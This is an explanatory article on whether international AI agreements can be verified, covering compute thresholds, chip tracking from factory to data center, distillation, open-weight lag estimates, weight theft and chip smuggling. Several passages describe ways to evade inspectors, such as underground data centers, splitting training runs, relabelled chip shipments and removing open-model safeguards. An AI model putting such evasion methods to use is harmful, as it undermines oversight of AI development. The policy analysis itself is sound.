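# Whether the rapid spread of AI know-how makes international AI agreements unverifiable

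## What an AI agreement would have to check

An international AI agreement is a treaty or looser arrangement in which governments promise to limit how they and their companies develop artificial intelligence. Researchers and advocacy groups have drafted several in recent years, mostly out of fear that companies will soon build systems that nobody can control. All the drafts face the objection that governments can't tell whether their rivals are complying, because AI know-how spreads too easily to track. Developers publish their algorithms or lose them to leaks, and anyone who has the file of a finished model can copy it in minutes. The usual answer is that inspectors can track chips instead, since the most capable models take thousands of specialized chips to build, and somebody has to make, ship, house and power them.

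Whether that answer works depends a good deal on what the agreement limits.

### What goes into a model

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. The biggest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Developers start with random weights, run text or other examples through the function, and use an automatic procedure to adjust the weights so that the outputs improve. This process, called training, has three inputs: algorithms (the design of the function and the procedure for adjusting it), data (the examples), and compute (the computing work and the hardware that does it).

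When training ends, the model's weights are saved as a file. Anyone who has the file can run the model, which specialists call inference, and can also train it further. Some developers let anyone download their models' weights. These are called open-weight models.

Algorithms, data and weights are information, so a thief can copy them without taking the originals, but a chip can only be in one place at a time. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) makes this difference the basis of its case for limits, arguing that software crosses borders easily and costs almost nothing to reproduce, while large amounts of AI hardware are scarce, expensive and easy to count.

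### Four things an agreement could limit

The most common proposal is a cap on large training runs. To check compliance, an inspector needs to know how many chips a facility holds, how fast and how long they run, and what they are used for. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt that could last decades. Under the draft, a developer planning a medium-sized run must first hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. On-site American and Chinese inspectors check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and the run starts once both have agreed in writing. A technical body can ask for copies of the model during training, but inspectors may not carry storage devices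 out of the building. The procedure is thorough for declared runs, but inspectors would have to find the chips before they could check an undeclared one.

An agreement could also restrict research on better algorithms, but this research is much harder to observe. A researcher with an idea for cheaper training needs only a whiteboard and some chips to test it on. Inspectors can instead monitor people, by tracking where specialists work, interviewing them, and collecting reports from whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. They also want inspectors to look for unfamiliar methods in declared training runs, since these would be evidence of forbidden research. That check would only catch violators who used their results in a declared run.

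Possession of weights is even harder to check, because an inspector would have to establish that a file is absent from every drive in a country. Scher and colleagues do not try to do this. They count between 50 and 100 models, as of mid-2025, whose training took more compute than their draft would allow, and they accept that nobody can stop people from using those with openly released weights. Their draft instead limits how much further training anyone may give such models, which inspectors would verify by checking chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that encrypt the weights during training, so that the file is useless without a key from an oversight body. Inspectors would then check the chips rather than the file. But such chips still need development, and they could do nothing about weights already in circulation.

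To check how models are used, an inspector has to know what chips are running at a given moment. Aguirre would cap the speed at which any AI system may operate. Scher and colleagues leave the use of existing models largely free, so their inspectors mainly need to tell whether a set of chips is running an old model or training a new one. But they warn that once somebody has trained a model that is dangerous merely to run, controls will have to cover inference too, and those controls would be more invasive. This is one of their main arguments for stopping early.

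Monitoring hardware is a good way to check how AI models are trained and a fair way to check how they are used. It doesn't directly show what research is being done or who has a copy of a model's weights.

### Detection in time, and certainty

"Verify" has a narrower meaning in this field than in ordinary speech. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) uses it to mean that nations can detect non-compliance, ideally with warning that is early (before the cheater has gained any meaningful advantage) and reliable (detection is very likely).

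Verification can be good enough without being certain. Wasil and colleagues examine ten methods, from satellite images to visits to chip factories, along with ways to evade them, such as putting a data center underground and pumping its heat into a lake. They concede that no single method is foolproof and rely on several overlapping ones to cover each other's gaps. By this standard, a regime can miss a few chips and still work, provided those chips cannot produce anything that matters before somebody notices. Demanding certainty would prevent almost any agreement, and American and Soviet negotiators were already arguing over how much checking was enough before the test-ban treaty of 1963.

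How high the chance of detection must be depends on what a government fears. Scher and colleagues note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, is credited with limiting the number of nuclear states even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired the bomb. They do not think an AI agreement could succeed with a similar record, because in their view a single superintelligence, built by anyone anywhere, would be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange. A government that agrees with them will want a much higher chance of detection than one that mainly worries about falling a year behind a rival.

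### From chips to FLOP

Most proposals state their limits in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is the total number of them. Hardware speed is in FLOP per second. The two are easy to confuse, and the link between them is a multiplication:

total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

The standard unit of hardware is the H100, a data-center chip from the American company Nvidia. Scher and colleagues put its speed at 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or about 10¹⁵. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so suppose they achieve 40% of that. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. Then:

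- 10,000 H100s yield about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP;
- 1,000 yield about 3 × 10²⁴;
- 100 yield about 3 × 10²³.

Fewer chips can reach the same total by running for longer, so an agreement can turn a ban on big runs into a rule about hardware. Scher and colleagues would require every cluster of more than 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility. Smaller sets could stay outside these facilities. At 40% of full speed, 16 H100s need about 18 days to perform 10²² FLOP, the point at which monitoring begins in their draft agreement. Their estimate of around one week assumes the chips run at almost full speed. To reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where their ban begins, the same 16 chips would need about five years, or two at full speed. Cheating at that scale is possible, but slow enough that others would have a decent chance of noticing.

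The obvious way to evade the agreement is to spread one run over many small sets of chips. The draft tries to prevent this by treating chips as one cluster if they share a site, have a fast enough connection, or work together on the same job wherever they are. An inspector can check whether chips share a site by visiting it, but has to know what the chips are doing to tell whether they are working on the same job.

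An agreement would also need rules for counting compute. Chips perform more operations per second on shorter numbers, so Scher and colleagues count either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw total, whichever is higher. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a larger one, is harder to account for, because the new model may have needed little compute of its own. Aguirre would add the compute used to train the larger model to the smaller model's total. That rule is sensible, but an inspector could apply it only by knowing where the training data came from, which a count of chips does not show.

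### Where the proposals draw the line

Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities rather than computing operations, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for dangerous capabilities miss the dangers that nobody thought to test for. Compute can be measured in advance, but it is only a rough proxy for capability, which Aguirre describes as itself a proxy for risk. Better algorithms also keep lowering the compute that a given capability requires, so any threshold would soon need to be lowered.

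Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that four give numbers. Three are the drafts already mentioned, and the fourth is *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Miotti and colleagues, whose figures are taken from Koopmanschap and Barten. The last column applies the formula above, again at 40% of full speed.

| Proposal | Main limit on a training run (FLOP) | Lighter rules from | Rules on hardware speed | H100s that reach the main limit in 90 days |
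|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Ban above 10²⁴; above 10²³ for further training of existing models | 10²² (approval and monitoring) | Clusters above 16 H100s only in monitored facilities | about 320 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵, cited as a trigger for scrutiny | none given | 10²⁰ FLOP per second, cited as an example | about 3,200 |
| Miotti and colleagues | Ban above 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ (license) | Ban above 10¹⁹ FLOP per second; license from 10¹⁷ | about 320,000 |
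| Aguirre | Ban above 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ (reporting and registration) | Cap of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on running a model; extra checks on clusters from 10¹⁸ | about 320,000 |

Two entries differ from Koopmanschap and Barten's list. Their list records 10²⁵ as a strict ban by Al Ramiah and colleagues, but the group's discussion of thresholds describes it as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite, with higher scrutiny for anyone who crosses it. Koopmanschap is an author of both papers, so he may well know what the group had in mind. The list also describes Aguirre's lower tier as licensing, but for training runs he asks only for reporting and registration. He wants regular permission from a remote overseer for fast clusters of chips.

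The bans' compute thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand because the bans have different purposes. Scher and colleagues set theirs slightly below the training compute of near-frontier models in mid-2025, such as the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They acknowledge that nobody knows at what scale the danger starts, and they want a margin for better algorithms. Aguirre set his above the compute used for any model trained when he wrote. He intends it as a backstop against superintelligence and leaves the systems below it to liability law and national regulators.

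An inspector looking for 320,000 H100s is looking for a warehouse, which is hard to hide. A set of 320 fits in a room and is far smaller than the roughly 10,000 below which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to become unreliable. Whether anyone can verify an AI agreement therefore depends on the threshold it sets, and people who disagree about it may simply have different thresholds in mind.

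### Three tasks

Suppose governments have agreed on a threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break the agreement must be kept under control. They build on the draft by Scher and colleagues and divide the work into three tasks.

An AI agreement would have to bring all new chips under monitoring by following each one from the factory to a facility that inspectors can visit. Inspectors would then have to check that monitored chips are used within the rules. If they cannot confirm what some chips are being used for, they can have them switched off and check that they stay off. Inspectors would also have to find chips that were never declared. Governments should declare most existing hardware when they join, so the search would be for whatever they left out.

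The tasks depend on each other. If every new chip goes into a monitored facility, the hidden stock cannot grow, and inspectors only have to search for chips that existed when the agreement began. Scher and colleagues rightly argue that this search is necessary even if rising chip production soon makes the old stock a negligible share of the total, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Under the ban they propose, 320 missing H100s are enough for a violation within 90 days.

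Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as thresholds fall, but they find that existing proposals focus on chips that are already monitored. Their analysis covers only specialized AI chips, not consumer graphics cards. They also set aside whether governments would tolerate intrusive verification, which could easily be the tighter constraint.

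## The claim that algorithms and weights spread too fast to be checked

Koonin (2026), a physicist and former under secretary for science at the US Energy Department, makes the fullest recent case that AI agreements can't be checked. In *Regulating AI Development*, a working paper for Stanford University's Hoover Institution, he accepts that governments can regulate how companies use AI within their borders, but doubts that they can limit the development of more capable systems worldwide. His first reason is the difficulty of verification.

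Koonin argues that the knowledge a developer needs is already published. He lists the transformer (the design behind today's language models), reinforcement learning from human feedback (a way of training a model on people's ratings of its answers) and scaling laws (formulas that predict how much a model improves with more compute). A model's weights are files that anyone can copy in seconds, send abroad and run without any outward sign. Training a model with 70 billion weights on a rented cluster of chips looks like weather forecasting from the outside. Koonin writes that "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice" for a determined developer.

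Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, are mainly worried about China, which they expect to cheat on any treaty. They describe the AI contest as one over chip-hours, weights, engineers and electricity, and say that none of these can be inspected or capped. They argue that arms control counts and caps weapons, whereas the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any change in anyone's inventory. According to a note on the article's first page, Claude 4.7, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, largely wrote the middle section, which includes this passage. The ideas came from a conversation between the model and one of the authors, and the authors edited the text. The passage could still be right, but it is weak evidence that two more experts studied inspections and reached Koonin's conclusion.

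Put together and stated as strongly as possible, the argument runs like this:

1. The methods for building capable AI are public, or become public soon after somebody discovers them.
2. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them in minutes and run the model unobserved.
3. Anyone can buy or rent the chips, and chips that are training a forbidden model look from outside like chips doing ordinary work.
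4. So a great many governments, companies and private groups could break a limit on AI development, and none of them would leave a trace that gives the violation away.
5. Nobody can verify an agreement if violations leave no such trace.
6. Therefore nobody can verify a limit on AI development.

The claims about methods and weights are close to true, but the claim about chips is weaker because it leaves out how many chips a violation requires.

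Lamberth and Scharre (2023) accept much of this in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, which is about military AI, but they reach a milder conclusion. They think a regime meant to keep the technology from spreading would probably fail, and that its ubiquity makes arms control difficult but not always impossible. In their account, spread makes arms control harder because more countries have to agree to it. Software is also hard to control because a government can update it after the inspectors leave, far faster than it could build another missile.

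Lamberth and Scharre's historical examples include a series of agreements that European powers signed between 1868 and 1936 on exploding bullets, poison gas, submarines and aircraft. None of these tried to stop the spread of chemistry or the internal combustion engine. Several failed, and they attribute this to the way the weapons worked in war. Submarines that surfaced to warn merchant ships, as the rules required, were easy targets. Cold War treaties later limited whole classes of missiles because a ban on only the nuclear-armed ones would have been harder to verify. Restricting computing hardware, which Lamberth and Scharre list among the possible routes to verification, would similarly limit something governments can see in order to control the AI that worries them.

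### Publication and staff moves

Even a rough description of a new method can be enough for others to reproduce it. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a program from Google-owned DeepMind that predicts protein shapes. A small academic team that knew only the outline of its design built a similar program within seven months. The copy scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for the original, and may have needed only half the compute.

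Something similar happened after OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Several rivals had their own within months, since developers put serious effort into reproducing a result once someone has shown it is possible. Epoch AI puts the training compute of one of them, DeepSeek-R1, at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with a very rough guess of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. The essay also repeats a rumor that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after the announcement.

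A company that learns a rival's method still needs chips to reproduce it. Even if it understood the method on the day of release, it would have to start a new training run, which might take three months. In practice, it first has to run experiments to find out what works. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that the published literature doesn't tell them everything they need to know.

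Researchers also spread knowledge when they gossip or leave the biggest companies for smaller ones, as when OpenAI staff went to Mistral AI in France. But plenty of researchers move the other way. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and notes that the vast majority of Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Nobody knows how much time a departing employee saves the next employer. An inspector could in principle find out that somebody has changed jobs, but not what that person told new colleagues.

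### Distillation

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, lets a developer catch up without learning anyone's methods. The term now covers training on the text of the answers alone, though some people reserve it for training on the stronger model's probabilities for every possible output, which ordinary customers rarely see.

DeepSeek used only 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), to distill R1 into several smaller models, which were versions of Qwen2.5 from the Chinese company Alibaba. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition, against R1's 79.8%, and 62.1% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, against R1's 71.5%. The version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9% on AIME and 33.8% on GPQA. Distillation can therefore give a somewhat smaller model much of the original's ability,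 though a tiny model gains much less.

Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of distilling its Claude models. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, that would be 100 billion tokens, about 25 times what DeepSeek used. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made the same accusation against Moonshot when it released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The blogger ignacyr notes in *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper* that Kratsios gave the public no proof. Moonshot replied that Kimi K3 came out only 37 days after Anthropic's Fable 5, which was too little time to train such a model. That reply addresses distillation from Fable 5, but it doesn't rule out distillation from earlier Claude models.

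Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the compute needed severalfold, but by less than tenfold. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size on several tests while training on a sixth of the tokens. Distillation was only part of its recipe, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving in tokens. Distilled models also tend to do better on well-known tests than elsewhere. A developer who wants strong reasoning in many settings still has to train the model by trial and error, which takes additional compute.

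An inspector who counts chips can hardly see this channel, since what crosses the border is ordinary text sent to what may look like an ordinary customer. But the company that owns the model controls the source. If it keeps its best model to itself or sells access only to customers it has vetted, outsiders have nothing to distill.

### Open release

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can immediately download the whole model and keep it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute, says the developer can then no longer monitor or ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. Users can also remove the existing safeguards.

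Open release is also the best-measured channel, because anyone can test an open-weight model and compare it with the closed ones. The usual measure is a lag in months. Epoch AI calculated this lag for every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and published the average. For each day, it took the open model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number, and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than that open model. The lag is the time since that date. A stricter version, which requires the open model's estimated score to be higher than that of the model it is catching up with, gives a longer lag.

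AISI tests hacking instead. It gives models 70 tasks, from exercises for a technically minded novice to problems for an expert with ten years' experience. It also has them attack simulated company networks, the best known of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. An open-weight model's lag is the age of the closed model that does about as well. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), publishes its own estimates, one of which appears in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The newest figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's results.

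| What was compared | Source | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Best open models, many benchmarks, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months; 6 on the stricter version |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, many benchmarks, tested April 2026 | CAISI, in Digital Watch | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, separate hacking tasks, June 2026 | AISI | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, attacks on simulated networks, June 2026 | AISI | almost 7 months |
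| Open models, visual reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | Epoch AI | about 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, hacking index, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |

GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are models by Zhipu AI, which now calls itself Z.ai. These numbers show no clear trend. AISI found that the lag on hacking was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and has since shrunk, while Epoch AI found that the general lag averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025 and has since grown slightly. The October figure for hacking is longer than AISI's figure for separate tasks, but the two groups use different tests.

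The shorter estimates are probably too short. Developers of open models seem to tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison posted on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public benchmarks underestimate the gap, which is almost twice as large on private ones. Companies with closed models also don't always release their best ones, so the true frontier may be further ahead. However, AISI thinks it slightly underrated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

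A lag measured in months also does not show how much better the leading models are. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares scores in June 2026 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, level with a closed model only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model already scored 60.

Kimi K3 briefly seemed to make all these estimates obsolete. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that it beat the best American models at designing web pages and tied with one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a popular chatbot ranking. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China's lag was down to "a matter of weeks", according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. UK AISI and CAISI then tested its hacking. In their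 *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. In 41 exercises on flaws in Google's Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so 20 times on average. It did beat GLM-5.2, and it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts.

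Fedasiuk's estimate is therefore hard to accept in general, though it may hold for web design. A lag of four to eight months fits most of the evidence. For an agreement, this means that if developers keep behaving as they do now, the rest of the world can expect to have a dangerous ability within a year of any company training a model that has it.

### Theft, and the size of a file

A thief who copies the weights of an unreleased model has no lag behind its developer. Such thefts are hard to count, because a successful thief has every reason to keep quiet and need not enter the stolen model in any public test. The time needed to copy the weights, however, is easy to calculate.

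A model with 1 trillion parameters, each stored as one byte, is a 1-terabyte file, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries 10 billion bits per second, which is ordinary for a data center, sends it in a little over 13 minutes. The 70-billion-parameter model in Koonin's example takes 56 seconds, so his "seconds" is fair. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 shockwave Chinese dominate open frontier models* (2026), and would take about 37 minutes at one byte each. Someone who didn't trust the network could carry any of these files out on a portable drive.

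Running the model is harder because, to answer at a useful speed, the chips have to hold all the weights in their own memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the trillion-parameter model needs 13 of them, and some more in practice because the chips also have to store the text they are working on. Thirteen H100s cost about $400,000 at 2025 prices. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires monitored facilities only for groups of more than 16, so these 13 could stay outside them. A thief with that much hardware could use the model privately but not serve millions of customers.

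Training a model with a trillion parameters is even harder than running one. Qwen3-Max, a closed model by Alibaba, is about that size, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though it labels the estimate speculative. The 13 chips that could run such a model would need about 90 years to train it at 40% of full speed, even if they had enough memory for training. Finishing in 90 days would take about 4,800 chips.

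The same model takes 13 minutes to copy, 13 chips to run and thousands of chips to train, so the sceptical argument is strongest for copying and weakest for training.

### Many possible violators, few large clusters

The spread of know-how weakens an agreement by increasing the number of parties that could break it. Koonin counts dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions that pursue frontier AI, and that many probably do have people who understand the methods. An agreement between two or three governments would eventually have to deal with all of them.

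Copies of weights also end up in so many places that nobody could check who has them, and people need less and less hardware to use them. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the performance of the best models within a year or less. Koonin writes that a bedroom can now be a laboratory, and he is right about someone who wants to run last year's frontier model or adapt it to a new purpose.

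The claim that algorithms and weights spread too fast to be checked is wrong about developers who want to train this year's models. They still need a building full of chips, and the spread of know-how doesn't make that building smaller. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI examined replication, staff moves and distillation, and concluded that they probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Companies with good researchers but few chips consistently lag behind, which wouldn't happen if methods were all that mattered.

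The number of actors who could commit a violation therefore depends on the threshold. The 320 H100s needed to break Scher and colleagues' ban in 90 days cost about $10 million at the same 2025 prices, which a great many companies, universities and criminal groups could afford. Aguirre's ban has a threshold a thousand times higher, and the chips alone would cost about $10 billion. Few governments and very few companies could pay that, and fewer still could hide the purchase.

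Koonin's example sits near the bottom of this range. Training Llama 2-70B, a model of exactly the size he mentions, took Meta about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. About 260 H100s could do that in 90 days, and an agreement that had to catch every such run would be very hard to verify. But Epoch AI also gives speculative figures of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, which would take about 21,000 and 160,000 H100s over the same period. Koonin shows that small runs are easy to hide, but he applies that conclusion to runs of every size.

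Even someone who rents a cluster with a credit card for a small run leaves a name, a payment and a record of use with the company that owns the chips. A foreign satellite can't see these records, but a government that has promised to enforce an agreement can order its cloud companies to check them.

A better version of the sceptics' case is that the spread of know-how lets a smaller cluster do the work of a large one, which does eventually help a cheater to hide. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, just below the 150 that GPT-5 had scored five months earlier, and the margins of error overlap widely. Its training took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of the estimate for GPT-5. A run of that size would need about 1,900 H100s for 90 days, few enough that satellites might well miss them. Some of the reduction may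 come from distillation and some from better algorithms, which lower the compute that any violation needs. But compute requirements take time to fall, and one can try to measure how long, so it doesn't follow that verification is impossible from the start.

The channels also differ in how they can help a violator once an agreement is in force. Theft, distillation and open release all copy something from an already trained model. If inspectors could stop every new training run above the threshold, these channels would still spread the abilities of existing models, but there would be no stronger models to copy. New ideas, however, would keep making forbidden abilities cheaper to develop even if everybody obeyed the limit on training.

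### The comparison with nuclear material

Koonin rests much of his case on a contrast with nuclear weapons. He argues that states have contained those weapons fairly well because making them takes large plants and rare materials. Satellites can photograph an enrichment plant, instruments can detect a test explosion, and nobody can download weapons-grade uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency therefore has nuclear facilities and materials to inspect. In his view, AI development has none of these properties.

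On this account, inspections work because of materials and buildings. They don't require the physics to stay secret, and a good deal of nuclear know-how did spread. Dodge and Hochberg recall Atoms for Peace, the program President Eisenhower proposed in 1953 to share nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programs. They offer this as a warning against international frameworks, which is fair, but it also means that nuclear inspectors have long worked in a world where many people knew roughly what to do and lacked the material. In AI, published methods are like the physics, and large numbers of advanced chips are like the uranium.

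Koonin would presumably reply that chips have too many innocent uses. He writes that a data center for advertising or weather modeling differs from one that trains language models "only in degree, not in kind." That is broadly true, but a compute threshold is a limit on degree, as are many nuclear limits. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, a bomb typically needs about 90%, and the same centrifuges can produce either, so inspectors measure the enrichment. The harder part of Koonin's objection is that inspectors can learn the enrichment of uranium from a sample, but finding a data center doesn't tell them what its chips are computing. This difficulty in inspecting known facilities would exist even if every algorithm were a state secret.

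The two sceptical papers also disagree about whether AI has a physical bottleneck. Koonin argues that AI is even harder to detect than biological weapons, because companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences and AI offers no equivalent. Dodge and Hochberg say that the United States and its allies control bottlenecks in advanced chips and the machines that make them, and that these could last another five to ten years. They want strict controls on hardware, cloud access and even chips that buyers already have.

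Dodge and Hochberg don't regard chip controls as a step toward verification, since a country can refuse to sell chips without its rival's help, while inspections need the rival's consent. They also give evidence that the present controls leak. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misstated where servers with restricted Nvidia chips were going. The news agency Reuters reviewed more than fifty Chinese tender documents and found at least eleven organizations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. Any plan to count chips has to account for such cases. But it is hard to argue both that governments should control chips already in circulation and that inspectors can't check computing capacity, because controlling a chip requires knowing where it is. Dodge and Hochberg's claim that inspectors can't check electricity is even harder to accept, because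 power stations are too large to hide easily.

Nuclear material is nevertheless easier to control, for two reasons that Koonin could have emphasized more. First, the compute needed for a given AI ability shrinks every year as more people study the subject, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not. Second, a state that secretly makes one bomb has only that bomb, whereas a secret training run gives it a file that it can copy as often as it likes, that others can steal, and that no later agreement can reliably remove. This supports the view of Scher and colleagues that an AI agreement could not tolerate as many failures as the Non-Proliferation Treaty has had.

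Koonin does favor narrow agreements on uses with great dangers and few benefits, such as AI-assisted design of biological weapons and AI attacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons, and he thinks these would be easier to verify. Governments may well find them easier to accept, but they seem harder to check than a cap on large training runs. A small team could adapt an open-weight model to design pathogens on a few chips in an ordinary office, without any of the outward signs that he says AI generally lacks. The screening of DNA orders, his template for such agreements, might catch the team when it tried to buy the DNA, but it would not reveal that the AI model existed.

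## Tracking chips and building checks into them

Inspectors can track chips even if they can't track ideas or files, as long as they start early enough. The best place to start is the factory, because only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, and the chips are much harder to count once they have passed through several owners.

### From the factory to the data center

Lithography machines use light to print a chip's circuits onto a silicon disc called a wafer. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips (the kind that do calculations), including those that Nvidia designs. It also packages them, which means mounting each processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory that feed it data. Koopmanschap and Barten find that no other company can match TSMC's advanced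 packaging in scale or yield (the share of chips that work). Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory.

An inspector can compare counts from each stage of production. The number and speed of the lithography machines limit the number of wafers. An H100 has five working stacks of memory, so if the memory makers delivered 500,000 stacks for H100s, TSMC should have packaged about 100,000 chips, minus defects. To hide part of its output, a factory would have to falsify its own records and get its suppliers to falsify theirs.

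Koopmanschap and Barten think this tracking is feasible all the way to the data center. If it failed, governments could halt production, since there are so few factories. A factory for frontier chips is too large and complex to build in secret today. That could change if efficiency gains made simpler chips dangerous, though by then hidden data centers would already be the bigger problem.

China complicates chip tracking because Huawei designs AI chips that Chinese factories make with older lithography machines, so inspectors would need access to those factories too. These machines need maintenance, often by the manufacturer's staff. The Match Act, a bill in the US Congress, would originally have barred companies like ASML from servicing restricted machines. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the current version only makes them ask for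 American permission. Under an agreement, visiting technicians could help confirm where the machines are and whether they are running, which is a reason to allow their visits.

Many more companies handle the chips after packaging. Server makers build them into servers, distributors resell the servers, and cloud companies install them in dozens of countries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), still favors tracking chips over searching for secret data centers. A violator may be able to spread one training run over many buildings, and the narrow supply chain gives inspectors a place to start.

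### What a registry would record

A chip registry lists the owner and location of every AI chip that an agreement covers. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include one, though only three include inspections of chip factories.

A chip's registry entry would begin at the factory with its serial number and computing speed. Recent AI chips contain a private key, a secret number that lets them sign messages. The registry would hold the matching public key, which anyone can use to check a signature but not to forge one. The seller and the buyer would both report each sale, so a missing report would prompt questions. Inspectors could visit a data center, pick chips at random and compare them with the registry.

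Inspectors would also have to see broken chips or watch somebody destroy them. Otherwise, a company could report a few hundred working chips as scrap and move them elsewhere.

Governments would report the chips they already have in use, inspectors would count them, and cameras would then show whether any left the building. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language version of the report by Scher and Thiergart, says inspectors could start almost immediately with current technology. However, they would need to enter the data centers, and the registry of chips would start with gaps because hundreds of thousands or even millions of existing chips have no publicly known owner.

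### What smuggling cases show

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 but has kept nothing close to a full registry of them. Smugglers have exploited this, and their methods show where the controls fail.

In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) describes the usual smuggling route. A company in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Some shipments contain a handful of chips and others as many as 10,000. The same article cites a Financial Times investigation that found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in three months.

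Later cases are larger. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and others over servers bound for China. *Nvidia закручивает гайки* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, puts the value of those servers at about $2.5 billion. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* quotes Senator Mike Rounds's office as saying that reports have identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each.

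C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found a smaller flow in transactions between 2022 and 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, C4ADS identified $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips on regional trade routes. It also linked $4.6 billion in hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the American and Singaporean governments are investigating. The $4.6 billion covers everything Megaspeed allegedly bought, and that hardware may have stayed where it was supposed to. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says his company has counted all its chips there.

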